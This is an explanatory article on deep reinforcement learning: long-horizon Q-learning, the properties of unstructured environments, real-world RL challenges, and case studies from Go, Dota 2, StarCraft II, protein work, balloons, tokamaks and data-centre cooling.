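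Even with perfect value estimates, a single network has to learn which joint movement now will help reach a goal thousands of steps away. A hierarchical policy shortens the policy's horizon by using two networks. One chooses a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead, and the other chooses the actions that lead there.

Park and colleagues combined both ideas in a method called SHARSA. It learns from the recordings which subgoals are plausible and proposes 32 of them. It then picks the one with the highest estimated value and imitates recorded actions to reach it. A variant, double SHARSA, also uses value estimates to choose among candidate actions.

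The table shows success rates averaged over the five goals. The maze results use 100 million steps of data, and the others use a billion.

| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| IQL | Nothing | 0% | 19% | 12% | 17% |
| CRL | Nothing | 0% | 19% | 12% | 76% |
| SAC+BC | Nothing | 0% | 16% | 16% | 36% |
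| SAC+BC with $n$-step returns | Values | 0% | 71% | 36% | 91% |
| Hierarchical imitation | Policy | 27% | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| HIQL (hierarchical IQL) | Policy | 22% | 10% | 10% | 76% |
| SHARSA | Both | 21% | 96% | 71% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 16% | 98% | 72% | 68% |

The two SAC+BC rows are the cleanest comparison because they used the same networks and data. There, $n$-step returns raised success on the 20-button puzzle from 16% to 71%. CRL doesn't bootstrap, so its good maze score also fits the explanation, although its results varied widely between runs.

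SHARSA doesn't remove the problem. On the cube task, it solved one goal 99% of the time and almost never solved the other four. It did better on that task with 100 million steps (36%) than with a billion. In the maze, plain $n$-step returns clearly outperformed it.

### Does Q-learning scale?

In the 2025 essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park uses "scalable" to mean able to solve harder and longer problems with more data, computing power and time, rather than more problems of similar difficulty. He believes current Q-learning is not scalable in this sense for tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions.

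Park draws part of his evidence from the field's best-known successes. AlphaGo and its successors evaluated Go positions using search and the results of complete games, without one-step bootstrapping. Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses on-policy policy gradients, such as PPO. Park knew of no success on that scale from one-step Q-learning.

That pattern may have another explanation. On-policy methods need fresh attempts, which are easy to generate for board games and language models, so researchers in those fields had little reason to use anything else. The controlled experiments are therefore stronger evidence for Park's claim than the historical pattern. Park notes that a robot would need many months, and someone there to reset it, to collect as many samples as language-model training uses, but off-policy learning has taught a robot dog to walk in 20 minutes.

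In the online discussion of *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, one commenter instead attributed the problem to the number of possible states, which usually grows exponentially with the horizon, so Q-learning needs exponentially more data to estimate all their values. The commenter said on-policy learning avoids much of this problem because it samples only states near those its current policy visits. Another replied that the number of states matters only if the states have no pattern a network can learn.

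The robot tasks can't fully separate the effect of accumulating error from the effect of having more states. Lights Out has 65,536 possible light patterns with 16 buttons, about a million with 20 and almost 17 million with 24, and the solutions tend to get longer too. But the combination lock gains only one state per position, and ordinary DQN still got worse as the lock grew. Using $n$-step returns also helped on the puzzles without changing the number of states. Accumulating error is therefore a cause of failure, although the number of states may contribute.

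A long horizon doesn't have to require so much training either. For agents that use a table instead of a neural network, theorists have found an algorithm that needs a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, if the total reward per episode is at most 1. Nobody has turned that result into a deep learning method. Park notes that $n$-step returns and two-level policies only divide the horizon by a constant, so they will still fail when the task is long enough.

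### Acting in short sequences

One response is to make each decision cover several steps. This is action chunking, which roboticists first used for imitation learning. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, applied it to Q-learning. Their policy chooses a sequence of $h$ actions and carries out all of them before looking again. The critic estimates the value of the whole sequence:

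$$Q(s_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+h-1})$$

The critic's target adds up the rewards from those $h$ steps and then bootstraps, so value travels back $h$ steps at a time, as with an $n$-step return. But here the critic receives all the actions that produced the rewards as input. If the recorded agent dropped the cube, the critic assigns the low value to the sequence that includes the drop, not to picking up the cube. A smaller bias can remain if the recorded agent was reacting to chance events partway through the sequence.

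Chunks also help with exploration. An agent that moves one unit left or right at random for 25 steps typically ends up about 5 units from where it started. If it keeps to each direction for five steps, it ends up about 11 units away. Li and colleagues also keep the policy close to sequences in earlier recordings, so its exploratory movements look more purposeful. Their method, which learned from recordings first and then practised in simulation, outperformed the best earlier methods of this kind on a range of long tasks with rare rewards.

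The drawback of choosing actions in chunks is a larger action space. An arm with seven joints has to choose 35 numbers for a five-step chunk, and it can't react if something slips partway through. When Li and colleagues added chunking to an existing algorithm without keeping its actions close to those in the recordings, the algorithm performed poorly.

*SEAR* (Nagy, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses chunks without any earlier recordings. Its critic learns a value for the first action in a chunk, the first two, and so on, which gives it several training targets from each sequence. During training, the agent carries out a random number of the planned actions before choosing again, so it learns to make decisions in more situations. After training, it can replan before finishing a chunk. On the 20 hardest of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, its success rate was more than 20 percentage points higher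 than that of earlier methods.

The best chunk length also changes within a task. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 16-step chunks while an arm moves through empty space and single steps when it touches something. Many robot policies trained from demonstrations also output actions in chunks.

### Splitting the task in half

Chunking still shortens the horizon only by a constant factor. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, tried to do better by building long routes from shorter ones. If the fastest route from $s$ to $g$ takes $d$ steps, they define its value as $V(s,g) = \gamma^d$. A route through an intermediate point $w$ can't be shorter than the fastest route, so

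$$V(s,g) \ge V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

with equality when $w$ lies on a fastest route. The agent can therefore estimate the value of a long route by multiplying the values of its two parts. Joining two 1-step routes gives a 2-step route, joining two of those gives a 4-step route, and so on. A 4,096-step route takes 12 rounds of doubling, compared with 4,096 rounds of one-step bootstrapping.

Earlier attempts at this idea had worked only on simple problems. Searching every possible midpoint for the best one tends to select the one with the most inflated estimate. *Transitive RL* considers only midpoints that the recorded agent passed through between $s$ and $g$. It also gives more weight to short routes, since the values of long routes depend on the values of short ones.

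The researchers tested the method on three of the earlier tasks, again with a billion recorded steps. For comparison, they trained one agent by one-step bootstrapping and another on the actual number of steps in each recording, without bootstrapping.

| Task | One-step bootstrapping | No bootstrapping | *Transitive RL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 47% | 97% |
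| 24-button puzzle | 13% | 37% | 51% |

*Transitive RL* also matched the best $n$-step method on each task without anyone having to choose $n$. In the maze, however, it did no better than the agent without bootstrapping. In the larger puzzle, it trailed SHARSA and always failed at one of the five goals. The researchers left out the cube task because no method without a hierarchical policy made meaningful progress on it.

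The method also assumes that actions have predictable results and that the task is to reach a particular state as quickly as possible. But a robot's grip may slip while it carries a full cup, and it needs to avoid spilling as well as reach its destination. Park and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle chance events without bias, or rewards for anything other than reaching a goal.

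## What makes an environment unstructured

The fourth premise of the standard account was that unstructured environments supply samples slowly and at high cost. But cheap samples are only one of the things an Atari emulator gives a learning agent. For an agent that learns by trial and error, an environment is unstructured to the extent that it lacks the following:

- *A known state.* The agent observes everything that affects what happens next.
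- *A given reward.* Something scores each action automatically.
- *Free resets.* The scene returns to a starting state without anyone's help.
- *Harmless failure.* A bad action costs only reward.
- *Fixed conditions.* Objects, rules and goals stay the same during and after training.
- *Flexible time.* The environment can run faster than real time, or in many copies at once.

*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu et al., 2020) defines the real-world problem as learning without a known state, a given reward or resets. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) notes that real systems change, break and run slowly, and that there is often only one copy of a system.

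Roboticists used the word "unstructured" before deep reinforcement learning existed. *Field Robots* (Thorpe and Durrant-Whyte, 2001) applies it to mines, forests, farms, the air and the sea. *How Can Robots Succeed in Unstructured Environments?*, an undated robotics paper, contrasts a designer's computer model of a kitchen with a kitchen that people use. In the kitchen people use, a robot has incomplete knowledge and can't assume that its actions will work. Most cups still have handles and most doors still turn on hinges, but the robot has to find these regularities for itself.

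An environment can be real, large or random and still be structured. A welding robot works in the real world, but fixtures hold every part in a known position. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, but both players see the whole board and can easily start a new game. Backgammon depends on dice, but the odds never change. Conversely, a simulated environment can be unstructured, because researchers can withhold the state, the reward and the resets to study what happens without them.

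### Some hard cases

The table gives a rough judgement of what each setting provides.

| Setting | State | Reward | Resets | Harmless failure | Fixed conditions | Flexible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory cell | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Data centre cooling | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Stratospheric balloon | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Public road | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
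| Stranger's kitchen | No | No | No | No | No | No |

A data centre looks orderly and has many sensors, but its pumps wear, its workload shifts and an overheated server is expensive. A balloon that has to stay near a target has a simple reward, but it steers by rising or sinking into winds that blow in different directions, most of which it can't measure. Learned controllers have had some success in both settings, so reinforcement learning can work in an environment that lacks some of the six properties.

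Sources differ on how structured public roads are. *Real-time trajectory planning for automated vehicle safety and performance in dynamic environments* (2020) counts any environment with a lane to follow as structured. A University of Pennsylvania workshop announcement, *Robot Teammates Operating in Dynamic, Unstructured Environments (RT-DUNE)* (2018), describes both games and self-driving on well-known streets as at least partly structured. Treating roads as structured is reasonable for a program that plans a path, because lanes and traffic rules narrow its options. They help a trial-and-error learner much less, because it would have to crash to learn the consequences of crashing.

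### Removing the supports one at a time

Zhu and colleagues measured how much several of these supports matter. They used SAC to train a simulated three-fingered hand to move an object to a target position and angle, and counted the samples it needed before the object was, on average, close to the target during training.

| Observation | Reward | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | Given | 200,000 | 500,000 |
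| Exact positions | Learned from examples of success | 700,000 | 1 million |
| Camera images | Given | 800,000 | Failed |
| Camera images | Learned from examples of success | Failed | Failed |

Removing resets multiplied the number of samples the agent needed by 2.5, and replacing positions with images multiplied it by four. The agent failed when both changes were made together. If their effects had multiplied, it would have needed 2 million samples.

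Even the successes without resets were misleading, because once the hand had moved the object to the target, it kept practising there and did badly when a test started the object somewhere else. Resets provide varied starting positions as well as another attempt. Zhu and colleagues therefore alternated the main policy with a second policy that kept moving the object because it was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. They also trained a separate network to compress the images. With both additions, a real hand learned several skills from its own camera without anyone resetting the scene.

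### The nine challenges

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues drew up a longer list, which also covers software such as recommender systems. An algorithm for real systems may have to:

1. learn offline, from the logs of an earlier controller
2. learn on the real system from few samples
3. handle many continuous state and action variables
4. respect safety constraints
5. cope with a partly hidden or changing environment
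6. work with rewards that are unspecified, conflicting or sensitive to risk
7. explain its decisions to the system's operators
8. choose actions as fast as the system needs them
9. cope with delays in sensing, acting or reward

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built most of these difficulties into four simulated control tasks for *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They trained two strong actor–critic methods, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes per task with five random seeds. They first varied each difficulty separately, then combined several at three levels.

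At the easy level, actions and observations each arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. The simulator added mild noise, and sensors had a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for one step. Part of the machine also varied between episodes. For example, the pole on the cart could be up to 10% longer or shorter. Each observation also included ten meaningless numbers. At the hard level, actions and observations each arrived nine steps late and rewards 40 steps late, sensors had a 10% chance of failing for ten steps, and each observation included 50 meaningless numbers.

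The table gives D4PG's average score out of a possible 1,000.

| Task | No added difficulties | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Walking on two legs | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Walking on four legs | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid walking | 934 | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At the easy level, each difficulty on its own had left scores close to the best possible. Combined, the difficulties cut D4PG's scores by 21% to 89% and DMPO's humanoid score from 788 to 1.3. The humanoid scores given earlier for Sampled MuZero come from the same benchmark.

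Delays hurt performance partly because they break the Markov assumption. The agent sees an old situation while several of its earlier actions have yet to take effect, so its current observation is no longer enough to predict what happens next. Adding recent observations and actions to the input can help, and engineers did something similar for a robot vehicle with slow brakes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues deliberately used methods without special defences, so their results show how fragile standard agents are. Specialised agents may do better.

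Extra state dimensions were the exception, since even 50 meaningless inputs hardly changed D4PG's final score, though they sometimes slowed learning. The four-legged robot had 78 observations, the most in any of the four tasks, yet it learned faster than the two-legged robot, which had 18, because it is more stable. These results count against the view in *How Can Robots Succeed in Unstructured Environments?* that high-dimensional state is the most fundamental obstacle. They don't refute it, because an agent can learn to ignore random numbers, but the objects on a cluttered worktop may matter.

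### The arithmetic of real time

At ten decisions a second, 100 million steps take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days without a pause. If the machine needs a supervisor who works eight hours a day, the same training takes 347 days, plus time for resets and repairs.

Robots can make decisions much more slowly than they were designed to. One soccer robot, designed to make 30 decisions a second, took 62 minutes to complete 7,000 steps in a 2026 experiment. At that rate, about two steps a second, 100 million steps would take about 20 months. Some industrial controllers make one decision an hour, so 100 million steps would take them more than 11,000 years.

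Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trained agents in simulation for a trillion steps on 128 graphics processors. One robot making ten decisions a second would need about 3,200 years to match that. A million robots could do it in 28 hours if they worked without a break and shared what they learned.

### When the agent loses sight of the ball

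In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) trained a small humanoid robot to dribble a soccer ball into a goal. The robot relied on its own cameras and often lost sight of the ball when approaching or touching it. An agent that acts only on the current observation can't tell whether a hidden ball is at its feet or has rolled away.

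The standard remedy is memory. The best method tested maintained a belief, an internal estimate of the situation. When the ball was out of view, a learned model updated the belief by prediction, accounting for the robot's own movements. When the ball reappeared, the method used the new sighting to correct the belief.

Each method had 50 demonstrations and at most 7,000 steps. The researchers then tested the robot with the ball in five positions, two of them new, and counted a trial as a success if the robot scored within four minutes.

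| Method | Goals during training | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 0 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning without memory | 0 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with simple memory | 4 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning with a predictive belief | 9 | 100% |

The advantage of prediction over simple memory is less certain than it appears from the table. The simple-memory training run ended after 40 minutes, and the predictive method had scored only five goals by that point in its own training. In the test, the two methods differed by only one ball position. Five simulated runs per method give stronger evidence. Over the first 60,000 training steps, the average success rate was 60% with the predictive belief, 47% with simple memory and under 1% without memory. By 100,000 steps, the two methods with memory did about equally well. So memory was essential to the task, and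 prediction mainly made learning faster.

Memory helps only if the agent has seen some evidence of what is now hidden. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the examples of wear inside a motor and the mood of a recommender system's user, which an agent may have to infer from their effects.

### How many levels an agent needs

An agent may also do well where it trained and fail somewhere slightly different, as happened with the altered Atari games. Standard Atari tests can't reveal this because agents are trained and tested on the same game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates as many levels as researchers want, so they can train an agent on some and test it on others.

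They trained agents for 256 million steps on training sets of different sizes and compared DQN's small network design with a deeper one called IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
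| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

Agents trained on 100 levels overfitted, learning behaviour that suited those levels but didn't carry over to others. The deeper network needed far fewer levels to generalise, and adding randomness to actions during training also helped. But the number of levels needed depends on the game. Agents trained on 16,000 randomly generated mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones. It took 64,000 training mazes to nearly close the gap.

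*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, called Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on training levels. In one experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order, roughly as an Atari game presents them, and became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the levels came in random order, the results showed that the agents had learned almost nothing general.

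Researchers still use these tests in much the same form. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) uses 200 training levels per game, and *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses 500 harder ones. Both report improvements on new levels.

But the size of the gap can be hard to interpret. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared PPO agents with random play on eight of the games. On new levels of Heist, the agents scored 2.9 and random play 3.2, a difference that could be chance. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.9, about twice that of random play, without improving their score on new ones.

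The results also depended on how the agents chose actions. In Miner, agents that sampled actions from their policy's probabilities scored 5.9 on new levels, about five times the score of random play. The same agents scored 0.6, worse than random play, when they always took the most probable action. Of twelve published Procgen codebases that Keshari checked, nine didn't explicitly set which method to use in testing. Most of the new runs lasted only 8 million steps, a third of the usual budget for easy levels, so the scores don't show the best that current methods can do.

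Another approach is to generate new tasks without limit. *Kinetix* (2024) trains an agent on random two-dimensional physics problems, and the agent can then solve some handmade levels it has never seen. On this benchmark, the previous standard setup stopped improving before 10 billion steps. Beukman and colleagues used more than a million parallel copies and kept performance improving up to a trillion steps.

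In CoinRun and Procgen, the new levels come from the same generator as the training levels. A stranger's kitchen may differ from the training kitchens in ways that no designer thought to vary. Variety is also harder to obtain in the real world, since a computer can generate 10,000 levels very quickly, while training in 10,000 kitchens requires access to 10,000 homes.

### Exploring without breaking things

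If random exploration damages a machine once in 10,000 steps, a robot taking ten steps a second would be damaged about every 17 minutes, and a run of 100 million steps would damage it 10,000 times.

The usual mathematical treatment adds limits to the decision problem:

$$\max_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^k(\pi) \le V_k \ \text{ for each constraint } k$$

$R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $C^k(\pi)$ is its total cost under constraint $k$, such as minutes above a safe temperature, and $V_k$ is the limit on that cost.

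Some methods for this problem produce a safe policy but violate the safety limits during training. Others add a safety layer that corrects dangerous actions, and some agents trained this way have learned tasks without any violations. Engineers can also install a separate watchdog system that takes over in an emergency, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that the agent may then learn to rely on it.

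Each approach requires someone to state the constraints. Operators often leave them unstated because they seem obvious, and a well-run system's logs contain few violations to learn from. Caution also limits learning, because an agent that never leaves familiar conditions collects little data about any others.

### Rewards nobody has written down

A game's score defines success, but the owners of many real systems don't know exactly what they want until they see what an agent does. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that improving one measure often reveals others that need protecting. When they added a reward for respecting safety constraints to each simulated task, giving it more weight soon reduced violations, but too much weight ruined performance on the task itself.

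Success can be hard to measure even when the task is clear. The soccer robot calculated its reward from its own estimate of the ball's position, which could register a goal that hadn't happened, so the researchers counted real goals separately. An agent trained on such a reward may learn to produce false goals.

### Worlds that change after training

Pumps lose efficiency over time, and two robots of the same model behave slightly differently. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues changed properties such as friction or limb length after training, the policy often failed completely. Training on varied machines can prepare an agent for such changes, but in their experiments a wider range of variation slowed learning. Optimising instead for the worst case in a chosen range tends to make the policy overcautious.

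Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires step sizes that shrink over time. This conflicts with continuing to learn after deployment, which seems the natural way to handle a changing environment. Once its steps are tiny, an agent can hardly respond to changes, and a deep network may by then have lost some of its ability to learn.

### What better sample efficiency would not fix

Only one of the nine challenges is sample efficiency, which suggests an objection to the standard account. Many of the others concern specification or engineering, and an agent that learned from very few samples would still face them. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022), an overview of applications, likewise lists rewards, constraints, software deployment and business considerations alongside the problems of learning. A faster learner would still need someone to define what counts as a tidy room, would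 exploit a faulty reward sooner, and still couldn't see a cup inside a closed cupboard.

The objection is weaker for resets, safety and changing conditions, because learning from fewer attempts helps with all three. A person can put a cup back on the table 100 times but not 100,000. Fewer attempts mean fewer accidents, and an agent that adapts within minutes can adjust as a pump wears. A missing reward is also easier to supply when there are few enough attempts for a person to judge each one.

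## What the successes in games, science and engineering had in common

The fifth premise of the standard account was that deep reinforcement learning has succeeded only where the other obstacles were less severe. The usual evidence is three programs that beat expert human players: AlphaGo Zero at Go, OpenAI Five at Dota 2 and AlphaStar at StarCraft II. All three practised on a scale that no robot could match. But the two video games have huge action spaces, hidden information and matches that take thousands of decisions, so they weren't easy in every respect.

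### Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learned entirely by playing itself, starting from random moves. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. It then usually plays one of the moves it searched most. Afterwards, the network trains to predict both the search's choices and the winner. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples for the network.

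The first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that comes to more than a trillion simulations. This version then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat the strongest earlier program 89–11.

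AlphaGo Zero learned Go "without human knowledge" in the sense that it used no human games or strategy. The researchers still supplied the exact rules, the legal moves in each position, a scoring procedure, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. The rules also let the program search by trying moves and taking them back. The trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A robot would need a good model of a glass to try 1,600 ways of lifting it before choosing one. That model can be approximate and learned, as it was in DeepMind's later program MuZero.

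Training was smooth, without the oscillation or forgetting the team expected from earlier research. One likely reason is that the value estimates were trained on the actual winner of each game rather than bootstrapped from later estimates.

### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. An agent makes about 20,000 decisions in a match of about 45 minutes, typically choosing among 8,000 to 80,000 actions each time, with most of the map hidden. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which was trained with PPO for ten months. It beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though opponents abandoned more than 40% of the games it won.

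OpenAI (2019) had expected such long games to require new ideas, like hierarchical policies, but found that ordinary PPO was enough at a large enough scale. When the researchers changed a skilled agent's discount factor so that it looked 6 to 12 minutes ahead instead of three, it won more often. Deep reinforcement learning can therefore succeed despite a long horizon. However, the agent also earned points for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, and the researchers say these extra rewards were important.

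OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 characters, and a script decided which items to buy. The researchers tried training with up to 25 characters, but the agent didn't learn the new ones fast enough to reach professional level before the match. The agent received about 16,000 numbers directly from the game instead of a screen image, because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computing power needed many times over.

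The training method also wasted samples. In small-scale tests, using each sample two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times sometimes prevented the agent from becoming competent. A robot collects too few samples to discard them so quickly.

### StarCraft II

StarCraft II players build an economy and an army while most of the opponent's activity is hidden. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that the agent has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. The paper's program, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8% of rated human players in 2019. It had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds.

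AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which alone put it above 84% of players. Vinyals and colleagues then trained a league of 12 agents against one another and against past versions, because an agent that plays only its current self can learn strategy B to beat A, then C to beat B, then A again to beat C. Each agent's training system processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days and used each sample twice. A robot making ten decisions a second would need about 300 years to collect that much experience, roughly 95 billion different steps per agent. The Register (2019) estimated that the computing cost about $3.2 million at public cloud prices.

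The often-quoted figure of 200 years of play per agent comes from an earlier version of AlphaStar. That version trained for 14 days on one map and played only one of the game's three races, according to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*.

Smaller experiments show how much AlphaStar depended on human data and hidden information. Without human data, an agent rated 149, on a scale where a program that does nothing rates 0 and the game's "very easy" opponent rates 418. With all the human data, it rated 1,540. During training, the critic could also see the opponent's units, although the policy couldn't. In a test against fixed opponents, this raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%. A simulator can similarly give the critic the contents of a closed cupboard, but that information isn't available when a robot trains in a real kitchen.

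### What the games supplied

| | AlphaGo Zero | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 29 million games in 40 days | About 45,000 years of play in 10 months | 16,000 matches at once per agent for 44 days |
| Training hardware | 64 graphics processors for network updates | Up to 1,536 graphics processors for network updates | 384 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) |
| Practice environment | Exact rules | Copies of the real game | Copies of the real game |
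| Reward | Win or loss | Win or loss, plus points for progress | Win or loss, plus points for following human strategies |
| Resets | Free | Free | Free |
| Opponents | Its best version so far | Itself, mostly the current version | The league |
| Human games | None | None | 971,000 |
| Limits on play | None | 17 characters, some scripted decisions | Four maps in the final test |

Self-play also made exploration easier. Two beginners of equal strength each win about half their games, so even an agent that plays at random gets useful feedback from the start. The opponent then improves along with the agent. A physical task doesn't adjust to the learner's skill in this way, so a robot that can't open a jar fails every time.

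### Why AlphaFold is not an example

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained it by supervised learning, with no agent, actions or reward. People often list protein folding among the successes of reinforcement learning anyway, probably because DeepMind also built AlphaGo.

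The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that laboratories have measured. For each example, the network received the protein's sequence and those of related proteins. The related sequences were useful because two positions in the chain that tend to change together across them probably touch in the folded shape. The network predicted the position of every atom except hydrogen. To measure the error, the training program lined up the predicted and true structures at one amino acid, measured how far each atom was from its correct place, and repeated this for every other amino acid. It then adjusted the network to reduce the error.

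Jumper and colleagues also used the trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network on these and the measured structures. Training took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

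AlphaFold's training gives it more detailed feedback than a reward would, even though it refines its answer over several rounds, which may resemble a series of moves. The correct position of every atom is known throughout training, so the error shows which way each atom should move. A reward would have shown only how good the whole structure was. The known positions came from decades of laboratory work, since measuring one structure can take months or years.

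### Designing new proteins

Other researchers do use reinforcement learning on proteins, mainly to design new ones. In *Top-down design of protein architectures with reinforcement learning* (2023), Lutz, Wang and colleagues set out to build hollow shells from 60 identical proteins. Designers usually start with building blocks that already work and look for ways to join them. Lutz and colleagues instead specified the finished shell and searched for a building block that would form it.

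The search builds a protein by adding a straight helix or a short connecting loop to either end of the chain at each move. The program rejects moves that make parts collide, either within the protein or with its 59 copies. When the protein is complete, the program scores the whole shell, for example on how tightly it packs. It then makes the moves that led to high scores more likely in later attempts. A chain of 100 amino acids has about $10^{17}$ possible designs. Each attempt takes tens of milliseconds, and the researchers ran 10,000 attempts from each of millions of starting points.

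They refined 220,000 of the results with other software and made 368 in the laboratory. Of these, 208 dissolved as needed and two formed uniform shells of the right size. Detailed images of those two closely matched the designs. In a separate task of filling the gap between two protein rings, 11 of 32 designs formed particles of the expected size and shape. Berkeley Lab (2023) reports that one protein made with the technique stimulated blood-vessel formation in human stem cells and produced a protective immune response in mice.

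This is reinforcement learning, but not deep reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the search stores its move probabilities in a tree and neural networks are used only later, to choose amino acids and check designs. The program learned from a score calculated by computer, with no feedback from the laboratory results. That score was a weak predictor of what would work, since only two of the 368 shells formed properly.

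Later projects use neural networks more directly. *From Supervision to Exploration* (2025) lists systems that use PPO, Q-learning or AlphaGo Zero-style search to design enzymes, antibodies and other proteins. Most of their rewards come from programs that predict stability or binding. *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (2025) describes ProtRL, which adjusts a protein language model towards properties the user wants and includes laboratory experiments in the process.

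Reinforcement learning also has strong competition in protein design. *Bond-centric modular design of protein assemblies* reports more than 20 kinds of cages, sheets and lattices made from building blocks designed with generative networks, with 10% to 50% of designs succeeding. *De novo design of protein nanoparticles with integrated functional motifs* uses a diffusion model to create the parts for 60-protein shells. The success rates aren't directly comparable with those of Lutz and colleagues, because they were trying to make unusually small and tightly packed shells.

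### Balloons, plasma and cooling

Three physical systems are stronger evidence against the fifth premise, because the learned policies had to work outside a computer.

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. Each balloon had to stay within 50 km of a ground station, but it could only rise, sink or hold its height to catch a helpful wind. In 2020, Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported training a controller with a version of Q-learning in a simulator. The simulator added random variation to historical wind records, which miss small-scale winds. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, the learned controller kept balloons in range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's existing controller.

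The task had only three actions, and drifting out of range did little harm. But the simulator was only approximate, and nobody could reset the weather. The agent didn't need resets in the air because it had finished its trial and error before the flight.

A tokamak is a fusion device that uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an actor–critic agent in a physics simulator to control a tokamak in Lausanne. The trained agent set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It ran on the real machine without further training and produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. In the first demonstration, the average error in the plasma's boundary was under a centimetre.

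Physicists understand these magnetic forces well enough to simulate them, and each run lasts only a few seconds. A conventional controller started the plasma before handing over to the learned policy. The researchers also penalised the agent for entering conditions that the simulator modelled badly. The task was very fast and unstable, but it was also highly structured. In 2024, another team at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego trained an agent to avoid a type of plasma instability. They used a model learned from records of earlier experiments, so a physics simulator isn't always necessary.

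Data-centre cooling is harder to classify. In 2016, DeepMind announced it had cut the energy used to cool one of Google's data centres by up to 40%. Its system used neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict the effects of different settings, and recommended changes to human operators. This was closer to supervised prediction than to trial and error. A 2018 version controlled the equipment directly, within safety limits that operators set, and DeepMind reported average savings of about 30%.

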